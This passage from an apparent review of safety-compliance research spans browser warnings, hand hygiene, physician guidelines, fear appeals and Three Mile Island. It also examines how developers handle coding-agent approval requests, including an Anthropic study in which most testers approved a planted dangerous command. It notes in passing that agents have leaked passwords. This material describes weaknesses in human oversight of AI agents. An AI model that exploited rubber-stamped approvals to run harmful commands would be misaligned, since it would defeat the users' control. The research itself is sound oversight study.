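Wu and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, referrals and Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Developers who volunteer for a survey about agents may be unusually interested in them, and 64% of the respondents lived in the United States. The percentages therefore describe these 203 people, not developers in general. Self-selection can also distort the links between answers. For example, enthusiasts may both trust agents more and follow news about them closely.

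The $6 reward also attracted careless and fake responses. The researchers received 583 submissions and removed 251 for taking less than 13 minutes on a survey meant to take 20 to 30. One answer they rejected began "A strong survey response would be:". The strict time cutoff probably also removed some honest people who read quickly.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a second survey from 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues found similar habits. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

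Many of these people were selective rather than simply careless, since 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is roughly what one would expect from Herley's argument when there are too many requests to read them all. But selective checking works only if people can tell at a glance which requests are dangerous.

### How experts protect themselves

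Security experts and other internet users say they protect themselves in different ways. Ion, Reeder and Consolvo (2015), in *no one can hack my mind*, asked 231 experts and 294 other internet users for the three most important things they did to stay safe online. Experts most often mentioned installing software updates (35%, compared with 2% of non-experts). Non-experts most often mentioned antivirus software (42%, compared with 7% of experts).

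The non-experts were making an effort, but some of it followed advice that NIST later withdrew. About 21% named changing passwords frequently, compared with 2% of experts. Only 24% of non-experts used a password manager, a program that stores passwords, compared with 73% of experts. Ion and colleagues suspected that decades of advice against writing passwords down had made people reluctant to store them anywhere. One respondent preferred to memorise passwords because "no one can hack my mind".

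Experts ignored some of their own advice. Of the experts, 38% said they often clicked on links from people they didn't know, compared with 12% of non-experts. One expert who advised people never to open emails from strangers admitted, "I do all the time", but added, "I tell my mother not to". Several said they could tell when it was safe. They may have been right, but Ion and colleagues cite a study of a large company in which staff with technical job titles encountered more malicious software than others did. Those staff may have used computers more.

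Busse, Schäfer and Smith (*Replication*, 2019) repeated the survey in 2018 and found only minor changes. Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (*Replication*, 2025) surveyed 75 experts and 990 non-experts in 2024 and found larger differences.

| What people said they did | Experts, 2014 | Non-experts, 2014 | Experts, 2024 | Non-experts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used two-factor authentication on at least one account | 89% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
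| Used antivirus software | 63% | 85% | 33% | 73% |
| Had operating system updates installed automatically | 39% | 29% | 32% | 39% |

Non-experts had almost caught up with experts in using two-factor authentication. Persuasion may have played little part, because many websites now require a second login step. Operating systems also include virus protection, which makes separate antivirus software less necessary. Password managers still take some effort to set up, and 44% of non-experts did not use one, compared with 9% of experts.

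By 2024, experts rated automatic updates as the best advice, yet they were less likely than non-experts to use them for their own operating systems. Ortloff and colleagues suggest that the experts wanted more control over their machines. Some said they delayed updates until they knew the new version was stable.

The figures in the table are only a rough guide to change over time, because the samples differ. Half of the non-experts in 2014 were aged 25 to 34, compared with 17% in 2024. The share of experts from the United States fell from 47% to 5%.

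### Beliefs, confidence and worry

Wash's interviews could not show how many people held folk models of viruses and hackers, or how much those models affected behaviour. In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader (2015) asked a large representative sample of American internet users about these beliefs and what they did to protect their computers. People with weakly held beliefs were the least likely to say they took precautions. Wash and Rader concluded that more education is not always better and that different users need different messages.

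A crude but definite belief about computer viruses, such as that they come from disreputable websites, may protect someone better than a vague one, because people with no clear idea of how viruses work may not know where to start. But people who find the subject boring may neither form strong beliefs nor take precautions. If so, giving them firmer beliefs would not necessarily change their habits.

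*What we think we know about cybersecurity* surveyed 967 people and found that those who felt well informed about online safety felt less vulnerable to cybercrime and were less inclined to take security measures. They were also more convinced that cybercrime was serious, so they seem to have thought of it as a problem for other people.

*A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?* (2022), a representative survey in 12 countries, found that people who were more concerned about digital security tended to believe more misconceptions about it, while people who used protective measures tended to believe fewer. The people who used protective measures may have learned the facts while setting them up, or set them up because they already knew the facts.

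The evidence that knowledge leads to safer behavior is mixed. In 2016 the typical American internet user could correctly answer only five of 13 questions about cybersecurity, according to the Pew Research Center (2017). *Confident yet Concerned* used seven of those questions in a 2026 survey of computing students, and over 75% of the students got at least five right. The students also reported moderate to good security habits. That fits the idea that knowledge helps, but people who choose to study computing differ from the public in many other ways. *My data just goes everywhere* found no direct relationship between having a technical background and the steps people took to protect themselves.

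### Seven barriers for physicians

Most of these surveys measure only one or two possible causes. Medical surveys have the same problem. *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 120 surveys of physicians and sorted the reasons for not following guidelines into seven barriers. The table gives the share of physicians who reported each barrier, with an example of a similar barrier in computer security.

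| Barrier | Physicians reporting it: median survey (range) | Example from computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Not aware of the guideline | 54.5% (1–84%) | 12% of non-experts did not know whether they used two-factor authentication (Ion and colleagues) |
| Not familiar with its content | 56.5% (0–89%) | 16% of non-experts could not say how effective hardware login tokens were (Ortloff and colleagues) |
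| Disagreement with a specific guideline | No median given (1–91%) | Some non-experts delayed updates because they expected new bugs (Ion and colleagues) |
| Lack of confidence in being able to do it | 13% (1–65%) | An expert who helped ordinary users said they panicked when an update button appeared (Ion and colleagues) |
| Doubt that it will improve the outcome | 26% (8–90%) | 39% of non-experts thought password managers were ineffective (Ion and colleagues) |
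| Habit | 42% (23–66%) | A third of practitioners had become less careful with permission requests (Salerno and colleagues) |
| Outside obstacles | No single figure, though many physicians cited lack of time | Some websites do not offer two-factor authentication (Ion and colleagues) |

The ranges are more informative than the medians. The surveys asked different physicians about different guidelines, so the medians do not show which barrier matters most. In one survey, only 1% of physicians were unaware of the measles immunisation guidelines, while in another, 84% were unaware of a set of guidelines on preventive care. A publicity campaign might help with the preventive care guidelines but would be pointless for the measles ones.

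Researchers also tended to find only the barriers they asked about. Of the 120 surveys, 70 covered only one barrier, and none covered more than five. Researchers who ask only whether physicians have heard of a guideline can't learn whether they have time to follow it. Only three surveys measured both awareness and familiarity, and in all three, more physicians were unfamiliar with a guideline's content than unaware that it existed.

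Physicians also objected more to guidelines in general than to specific ones, often because they found guidelines in general too much like a cookbook. At least 10% of them disagreed in 41 of 43 questions about guidelines in general, but in only 29 of 47 about specific ones. A survey that asks people what they think of "official guidance" may therefore overstate how much specific guidance they would dispute.

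A physician's own experience can give them good reason to doubt that a recommendation works, even when it does. Cabana and colleagues give the example of advising patients to stop smoking, which raises the share who quit from about 3% to 5%. A physician who advises 100 smokers will see about 95 of them continue, and three of the five who quit would have done so anyway. The advice can easily seem pointless, although it would lead to 20,000 more people quitting for every million smokers advised. A developer who reads every command for a year and finds nothing wrong may likewise conclude that reading them is pointless.

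Later research on Dutch family doctors suggests that the barriers vary with the recommendation as well as the doctor. In *Why don't physicians adhere to guideline recommendations in practice?*, doubt about the outcome was a barrier to following 30% of key recommendations, and habit was a barrier to following 27%. Doubt was a particular problem for the guidelines on sinus infections and sleep disorders, while habit was a particular problem for those on eye inflammation and heart disease.

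In the survey by Wu and colleagues, almost three-quarters of the developers knew of an incident or a worrying practice, so few can have been unaware that agents posed risks. More likely obstacles from Cabana's list are habit, doubt that reading the requests would prevent anything, and having too many of them. But developers who knew of an incident may not have known the official advice, since someone can read about an agent that leaked passwords without ever opening the maker's security instructions.

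### Cultural cognition

Cabana's list has no separate category for people who reject a danger because accepting it would set them apart from their friends. Cultural cognition is the theory that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested this theory in a survey of Americans' views on climate change, comparing people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom with people who favoured equality and collective action.

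The two groups were furthest apart among the people who scored highest on science knowledge and skill with numbers. If ignorance caused the disagreement, the gap should have been smaller among these people.

Kahan and colleagues explained this as a conflict between personal and collective interests. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but an unpopular opinion may lose that person friends. Each individual therefore benefits from agreeing with the people around them, even though most of the harm from a mistaken belief falls on others. People who reason well may be better at finding arguments for their group's views.

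Critics can explain the same pattern by supposing that the two groups trust different sources. People who read a lot and reason well would then absorb more from their own side's sources, and so end up further apart. A survey taken at one time cannot easily distinguish this from Kahan's explanation, that people reason in order to fit in.

In a later experiment, described in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan's group gave people a table of invented results, telling some that it came from a skin cream trial and others that it came from a study of gun control. People who were good with numbers were better at reading the skin cream table. On the gun control table, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Other researchers' attempts to repeat this have had mixed results, so it is still doubtful that better reasoning makes polarisation worse.

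The theory also applies to fewer hazards than the climate results might suggest. People's views on climate change, unlike their views on carbon monoxide from a generator, have become a sign of which side they are on. A generator's owner also has a strong personal interest in being right about the danger. Kahan's survey measured how dangerous people thought climate change was, not whether they followed any advice. Its findings are most relevant to hazards that have already become political, where another factual leaflet is unlikely to bring the two sides together.

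### The limits of self-report and correlation

People's answers about their own habits can conflict within a single survey. In Ion's 2014 survey, 21% of non-experts said visiting only known websites was one of the main things they did to stay safe. When asked later whether they visited websites they had not heard of, only 7% said no.

Errors like this can make knowledge and behaviour seem linked when they aren't. Suppose 40% of people read permission requests carefully, whether or not they know much about security. If the knowledgeable ones also know what they are supposed to say, 60% of them might claim to read carefully. If the others answered accurately, a survey would then find that knowledge goes with care. This bias is unlikely to explain Wu's result, because the better-informed developers in that survey admitted to worse habits. But they may have had a stricter idea of what counts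 as "close review" and so described the same behaviour more harshly.

A survey also cannot show whether approving an action without close review was a mistake. Wu and colleagues point out that such approval can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. In their survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, and some may have done this instead of reading each request. Whether that is safe depends on how fast they can react and whether they can undo the damage, which they can't if the agent has sent a password to a stranger.

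Wu and colleagues questioned each developer only once, so they could not tell whether developers began approving quickly before or after hearing of an incident. Following the same developers for several months would establish the order. To find out whether the news changes what developers approve, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen half of them about an incident and then record what both halves approve.

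## Records of behaviour: warnings, approvals and evacuations

Hospitals provide some of the clearest evidence that people misreport their own safety habits. World Health Organization guidance asks doctors and nurses to clean their hands at five moments, such as after touching a patient and before a task that must stay free of germs. *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one’s hand hygiene compliance?* compared what surgical staff in six German hospitals said with what observers saw on ward rounds. Doctors and nurses said they complied more than 80% of the time at four of the five moments, but observers recorded a rate above 70% at only one, after touching a patient.

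The gap was widest before aseptic tasks. Doctors' estimate of how often they cleaned their hands was almost 62 percentage points above the observed rate, so the observed rate was at most about 38%. In general, staff overestimated most where they complied least. This is partly because someone who complies 90% of the time can't overstate it by more than 10 points. After the researchers allowed for that, the pattern was weaker and could have been due to chance.

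*Comparison of Perceived and Observed Hand Hygiene Compliance in Healthcare Workers* reports that doctors in the Saudi hospitals it covers complied 27% of the time and nurses 29%. Their beliefs about their own compliance had almost no relation to what they did, with correlations from −0.01 to −0.20. Researchers therefore could not correct the answers by subtracting the same amount from each, and a hospital could not have relied on a questionnaire to find the staff who needed help.

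### How being watched changes conduct

Observers' figures are often too high as well, because people behave differently when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* measured this effect in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. In the study's second phase, human observers recorded 65% compliance and an electronic system running at the same time recorded 71%, so the two methods roughly agreed. When no observer was present, the electronic system recorded 40%. The system ran day and night, so different working conditions at night may explain some of the drop.

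The size of the effect varies a lot. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites studies in which hand hygiene rates were 7 to 34 points higher under open observation than under secret observation. In another study it cites, staff cleaned their hands 21 times an hour with observers present and 8 times without.

According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the effect of being observed depends on how many chances there are to observe people, how low compliance normally is, and how easy it is to comply. Hand cleaning is easy because a nurse who notices an observer can use the nearest dispenser at once, whether the observer serves as a reminder or the nurse wants to make a good impression.

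The effect also helps to explain why staff ignore the guidance. Someone who cleans their hands when watched must know the rule and be able to follow it. Ignorance therefore can't explain most of the gap of about 25 points between watched and unwatched compliance in São Paulo, and more training would probably do little to close it.

Researchers can reduce the effect of observation on staff by hiding the purpose of their visit. In *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, observers in hospital corridors used a cover story. They stayed for no more than 15 minutes because earlier work had found that staff begin to clean their hands more often after about that long. Dispensers that record each use remove the need for an observer, but they don't measure how many times staff should have cleaned their hands. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* had to base its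 calculations on a standard patient, although real patients' needs varied widely.

### Twenty-five million browser warnings

Web browsers can record how people respond to warnings during ordinary use. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw, mostly in May and June 2013. Some warned that a site would install malicious software (malware), some that it was a phishing site, and others that the browser could not verify the site's identity (certificate warnings). In each case the user could turn back or click through to the site.

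| Warning | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Akhawe and Felt found that most users heeded every kind of browser warning studied except Chrome's certificate warning, although many security experts had believed that users ignored nearly all warnings. The data came only from people who had agreed to share it. Akhawe and Felt thought these people might be less cautious than average, in which case users as a whole would ignore warnings less often than the data showed.

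Users had good reason to treat certificate warnings differently. Almost all malware and phishing warnings were correct, so anyone who clicked through one was probably in danger. A certificate warning can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but it is usually caused by a badly configured website or network. The logs did not show which warnings were false alarms, so a 70% click-through rate could include many sensible decisions.

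The logs also suggest that some users thought about the warnings and others did not. Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Those who turned back took longer, with 47% deciding within 3.5 seconds. Chrome users clicked through 82% of the most common type of certificate warning but only 57% of those about expired certificates, so at least some seem to have noticed the difference. At the last step before reaching the site, about a fifth of Firefox users unticked a box that would have made the browser trust the site permanently.

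Technical skill did not make people more cautious. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings in Firefox, compared with 9% for Windows users. Linux does not protect them from typing a password into a fake bank website. This is consistent with the survey where security experts admitted to ignoring their own advice about links from strangers.

### Why Chrome and Firefox differed

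Much of the 37-point gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings had causes other than differences in how careful their users were.

Firefox users had to click three times to get past the warning, and Chrome users only once. The extra clicks stopped few people. About 85% of the Firefox users who reached the last click completed it. People seem to decide once, when they see the warning, and then click as many times as they need to.

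The warnings also looked different. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed a random group of Chrome users a copy of the Firefox warning in August 2013. That group clicked through 56% of the time, compared with 68% for users who saw the normal Chrome warning. The copy lacked Firefox's final confirmation box, which might have cut the figure by another 8 points. Design therefore explained 12 to 20 points of the gap.

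The experiment also tested whether a picture could make people feel watched. Users who saw a drawing of a policeman staring at them clicked through 69% of the time, slightly more often than users who saw no picture. A drawing of a criminal reduced the rate by only about one percentage point. Unlike the drawings, the observers that hospital staff react to are real people who might think badly of them or report them.

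Part of the gap arose because Firefox, by default, saved a user's decision to trust a site and did not show the warning again, while Chrome kept showing it. Akhawe and Felt gave the example of someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. For the same behaviour, Firefox would show two warnings and record one click-through, a rate of 50%, while Chrome would show ten warnings and record nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%.

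Chrome also blocked users from clicking through certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal. The study excluded warnings that users could not click through, which made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only 1% of Firefox's. Chrome's click-through rate therefore covered fewer of the sites where people are likely to be careful. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could account for up to 15 percentage points of the difference between the browsers.

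### What redesign achieved

After Google introduced a new certificate warning in August 2014, the share of warnings that Chrome users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the rise.

In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested the effects of new wording and a new design separately. With the old design, shorter wording without technical terms raised the share of warnings that users heeded only from 30.9% to 32.1%. Adding the new design raised it to 58.3%. That design made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced".

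The redesign got millions more people to follow the warning's advice, but most people still didn't understand the danger. The researchers asked a separate group whether ignoring the warning while checking email might lead to a hacker reading the email or to malware on the computer. Only 49% correctly chose the hacker, which is no better than guessing, though up from 38% with the old wording.

That is a gain if the warning is correct, but if it is a false alarm, the user has given up a visit to a harmless site. Some users may also have thought they could not continue. The researchers looked for complaints about this on Chrome's help pages and found none, but people who gave up or switched browsers might not have complained.

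### What fewer false alarms achieved

Google then reduced the number of repeated warnings. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember*, randomly varied how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to visit a site despite a warning. Users heeded 56% of warnings when Chrome remembered the decision only until the browser closed, 70% when it remembered for a week, and 75% when it remembered for three months.

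These figures don't show that people paid more attention. Suppose users see 100 warnings, heed 56 and click through 44. If the browser skips 20 repeats that they would have clicked through anyway, they heed 56 out of 80, or 70%, with no change in behaviour. This could explain the whole improvement from the one-week memory, though sparing people pointless interruptions is still worthwhile. Weinberger and Felt hoped that fewer false alarms would eventually make people take the remaining warnings more seriously, but their experiment did not test this separately.

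Mistakes also last longer when Chrome keeps a longer record of people's decisions to ignore warnings. When it deleted these decisions at the end of each session, people who saw the same warning again turned back 16% of the time, which suggests that some regretted their earlier choice. They turned back 21% of the time when Chrome saved decisions for one week and 26% when it saved them for three months. Google chose one week as a compromise.

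A better solution is to remove the cause of the false alarm. Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, studied more than 300 million certificate errors and found that faults in users' own devices and networks caused over half of them. Badly configured websites caused many of the others. Governments ran 65% of the most-visited sites that produced warnings, so people were learning from official websites to ignore official-looking warnings.

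One common cause of certificate warnings was a computer clock set to the wrong date, which makes a valid certificate look out of date. When Chrome showed a message explaining this, 53% of users corrected the clock before leaving the message, compared with 3.9% of those shown the general security warning. This comparison somewhat overstates the new message's advantage, because users could not click through it. But the new message also explained what was wrong and how to fix it, which the general warning did not. Acer and colleagues expected this and three other fixes to replace about a quarter of all certificate warnings.

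*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just as they responded to real warnings, to learn why they clicked. Their reasons varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, explained most of them. The remaining problems with browser warnings may therefore need many small fixes rather than another general redesign.

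### Approval requests in coding agents

Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, while a developer using a coding agent may get dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

A high approval rate alone does not prove neglect, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. Suppose developers receive 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. If they judged every request perfectly, they would approve 99.9%. If they rejected 300, the approval rate would be 97% whether those 300 included all 10 dangerous requests or none of them.

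Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they are willing to refuse the agent when they have something substantial to judge. But a developer might reject a plan just because another approach would be neater, so the contrast is weak evidence of whether people would spot a dangerous command.

To measure how often people reject dangerous requests, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic had a research company run a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command.

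Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habituation would produce such a decline, but some of it could come from differences between testers. Testers who click quickly may also get through more requests, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomised how late the dangerous command appeared.

About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early in the session, so fatigue during the session can't be the main problem. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, or failed to recognise the danger. Fewer requests might help with the habit, but someone who doesn't understand a command will need an explanation of what it does.

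The study has serious limits. Anthropic paid for it and used it to justify a product feature that replaces the requests, so the company had an interest in finding that people review them badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing could do real damage. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, as hospital staff do.

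The figure for developers working on their own projects could therefore be quite different from 13.6%, but it would have to be much higher for approval requests to offer dependable protection. Developers four times as vigilant as the testers would still approve almost half of the clearly dangerous commands. The testers' results are also a reason to doubt the practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they read requests carefully, although the testers were different people in a different setting.

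In response, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, instead of asking the user to approve each action. Users who had already chosen a different setting kept it. In October the company announced that it would make the same change in most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves.

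For most users, the maker has therefore largely withdrawn its advice to read every request, much as NIST withdrew its password rules. The remaining advice is closer to what Herley's arithmetic supports, since users need to make an effort only where a mistake would do serious harm. Anthropic's study did not test whether developers will read those few requests carefully.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, many people in Pennsylvania took far more precautions than officials advised. A reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted down on the 28th. Two days later, Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave, and people within ten miles to stay indoors. According to Dickinson College, as many as 140,000 people left over the next few days. Time's *Atomic-age pioneers start their lives again*, published soon after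 the accident, put the number at about 100,000 of the area's 650,000 residents.

The Philadelphia television station 6abc reports that tens of thousands more people left than had been advised to. Some of them disobeyed the governor's advice to stay indoors, and others lived too far away for any of the advice to apply.

The advice probably encouraged some of them to go. Parents learned from it that the authorities thought the area might be unsafe for a small child four miles from the plant, and a parent living six miles away had little reason to think the danger stopped at five miles. Families also tend to travel together, so if a couple with a toddler and two older children followed the advice for the toddler, all five might leave.

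Officials also seemed unsure of the facts. WHYY's *40 years later, the prospect of a Three Mile Island-related evacuation* reports that the governor had been receiving conflicting information all that morning, and that some families had begun leaving on the first day, before any advice to go. That evening Walter Cronkite, a widely trusted television newsreader, told viewers of a "remote but very real possibility of a nuclear meltdown". Someone who heard both men could reasonably conclude that officials were advising the least they thought necessary.

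Residents near Three Mile Island had no way to check the danger for themselves. One campaigner told 6abc that they were "running from something they couldn't see". Carbon monoxide is also invisible, yet people still run generators in their garages. Slovic's account of perceived risk fits this contrast, because the danger at Three Mile Island was unfamiliar, came from somebody else's reactor and could have harmed many people at once.

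Most people could also protect themselves. A family with a car and somewhere to stay could avoid the danger completely by leaving for a few days. Leaving would be a considerable nuisance, but they would have to do it only once, whereas a developer has to check an agent's commands repeatedly.

With hindsight, most of the people who left did not need to. Time reported that nobody had received a lethal dose of radiation. But at the time officials were worried that an explosion might force a general evacuation, so leaving early was defensible. An official who saw only the number of departures could conclude either that the public took the governor's warning very seriously or that it disbelieved his reassurance that everyone else could stay.

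## Controlled experiments on warnings and messages

Experiments that randomly assign people to different messages can show the effect of a warning more directly than surveys and records of behaviour, which rarely isolate it.

Experiments measure many different outcomes, so to compare them researchers often use an effect size called Cohen's *d*. The standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group vary, serves as the unit:

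*d* = (average with the message − average without it) / standard deviation

If *d* is 0.29, the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 61% of those who didn't. Suppose 20% of people would follow a piece of advice without the message, and people's willingness to follow it forms a bell curve. An effect of 0.29 on behaviour would then raise the share who follow it to about 29%.

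### Fear appeals

A fear appeal is an attempt to make people follow advice by describing the harm they may suffer if they don't. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 27,372 people in 248 groups, and found an average effect of 0.29 compared with a less frightening message or none.

That figure averages whatever attitudes, intentions and behaviour each experiment measured, so it doesn't estimate uptake. The messages frightened people much more than they persuaded them. In the 71 groups where researchers measured fear, it rose by one standard deviation.

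| Type of message | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Told people that they could take the precaution or that it worked | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Did not tell them this | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommended doing something repeatedly, such as exercising | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Concerned driving safety | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.33 |

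Fear appeals worked about twice as well when they included a statement that people could do something useful. This comparison is between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways, but some experiments tested the effect of the statement directly. In one by Wong and Cappella (2009), frightening antismoking messages had a large effect on intentions with such a statement (0.81) and no effect without one (−0.01).

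Frightening messages that offered no workable action still had a small positive effect on average. This does not support the stronger claim, associated with the extended parallel process model, that such messages backfire. There may be exceptions, however. When Leventhal and Watts (1966) urged people to have a chest X-ray, smokers who saw the more frightening message were much less likely to have one (−1.57). The study included only 52 smokers, so the true effect could be much smaller.

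High-fear messages did about as well as moderate-fear ones (−0.05), but the comparison included only 21 groups, and the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24.

Messages that stressed both the seriousness of the harm and the reader's own risk changed behaviour, while messages that stressed only the seriousness had no clear effect. Wash's interviews suggest that this is because people can agree that hacking is serious but still feel safe if they believe hackers only go after the rich.

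The results are least encouraging for official guidance to repeat a dull task indefinitely. They are also mostly about what people think and intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that experiment, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the fear appeal made no difference to how many got vaccinated.

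### From intention to behaviour

*Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) gives the best estimate of how far a change in people's intentions carries over into their behaviour. It combined 47 experimental tests in which researchers strengthened people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. The average effect was 0.66 on intentions but only 0.36 on behaviour.

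Suppose again that 20% of people would have followed the advice anyway. An effect of 0.66 would raise the share who intend to follow it to about 43%, while an effect of 0.36 would raise the share who do follow it to about 32%. A questionnaire handed out straight after the campaign would show a gain of 23 percentage points, about twice the actual increase in people following the advice.

The gap between intentions and behaviour varies, so officials can't correct every survey result by halving it. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions affected behaviour less when people had little control over it, and when circumstances encouraged habits. A developer who resolves to read every approval request has the second problem, because each request appears in the same place with the same button.

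Much of the research on security messages measures intentions rather than behavior. *When information security depends on font size* reports an experiment with about 1,500 people that varied how threatening a warning was and how prominently it appeared. People who saw the prominent, threatening version were more afraid and more inclined to protect themselves than those who saw the less prominent, milder one. But the differences between versions accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's intentions, and some of that effect would probably have faded before anyone acted.

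### Warning labels and habituation

*Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997) combined experiments on products with and without warnings and found that people behaved more safely when there was a warning. *Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels* (Argo and Main, 2004) looked separately at whether people noticed a label, read and understood it, remembered it, changed their judgement of the product, and complied. A feature that helped with one of these did not necessarily help with the others, so a brighter label may get more attention without increasing compliance.

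The effort a precaution takes can matter as much as the warning label. In *Effects of Cost and Social Influence on Warning Compliance*, Wogalter, Allison and McKenna (1989) gave volunteers a chemistry task with a warning to wear a mask and gloves. More of them complied when the equipment was in the room than when they had to fetch it from elsewhere. Compliance also depended on whether another person in the room, secretly working for the researchers, put the equipment on. The wording and the danger were the same throughout, so improving the label would not have addressed either cause.

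Repetition weakens even a good warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight, but it fell much less when the warnings changed appearance. The researchers then ran a three-week experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about what each app could access. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower for those whose warnings changed appearance.

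This is stronger evidence of habituation than Anthropic's finding that testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session, because each person saw the warnings many times and the changing version was randomly assigned. However, changing the design may make fake warnings harder to recognise, since genuine ones would have no fixed look.

A warning can also make people deal with the important part of the message before they continue. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, showed people the same pop-up repeatedly, then put critical information in a field that had been useless until then. People whose pop-up had briefly blocked them and directed them to that field were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw an ordinary pop-up.

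For a coding agent, this might mean making the developer type a database's name before the agent deletes it. By Herley's arithmetic, the extra seconds would be justified only for the few riskiest commands.

### Correcting false beliefs

A person can give up a false belief and still not follow the advice. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to a control group or to one of four messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The messages were an explanation that there was no evidence the vaccine caused autism, a description of the diseases, pictures of children who had them, and a story about a baby who nearly died of measles.

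None of the four messages made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. The message about autism reduced the false belief that vaccines cause it, but among the parents who liked vaccines least, it cut the estimated share who were very likely to vaccinate from 70% to 45%. The pictures increased belief in a link between vaccines and autism, and the story increased belief in serious side effects.

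These results helped to popularise the idea that corrections backfire, which later experiments have mostly failed to support. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that strengthened the false belief. That doesn't fully address the vaccine trial, in which the false belief weakened and only the intention to vaccinate moved in the unwanted direction. *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect* (Haglin, 2017) is more relevant. It repeated an earlier flu vaccination experiment in which Nyhan and Reifler had found a similar drop in intentions, but did not find the drop again. Nyhan himself concluded in 2021 that backfire effects were rare.

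The drop from 70% to 45% may well have been a chance result in a small subgroup. The finding that none of the four official messages raised parents' intentions to vaccinate is more relevant to safety guidance. Most parents already intended to vaccinate, which left little room for an increase, but the messages didn't persuade the reluctant parents either.

One possible reason is that a leaflet gives everyone the same answer, whatever their reasons for doubt. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, tested answers tailored to each person. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. An AI model then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by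 about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the believers came to doubt the theory.

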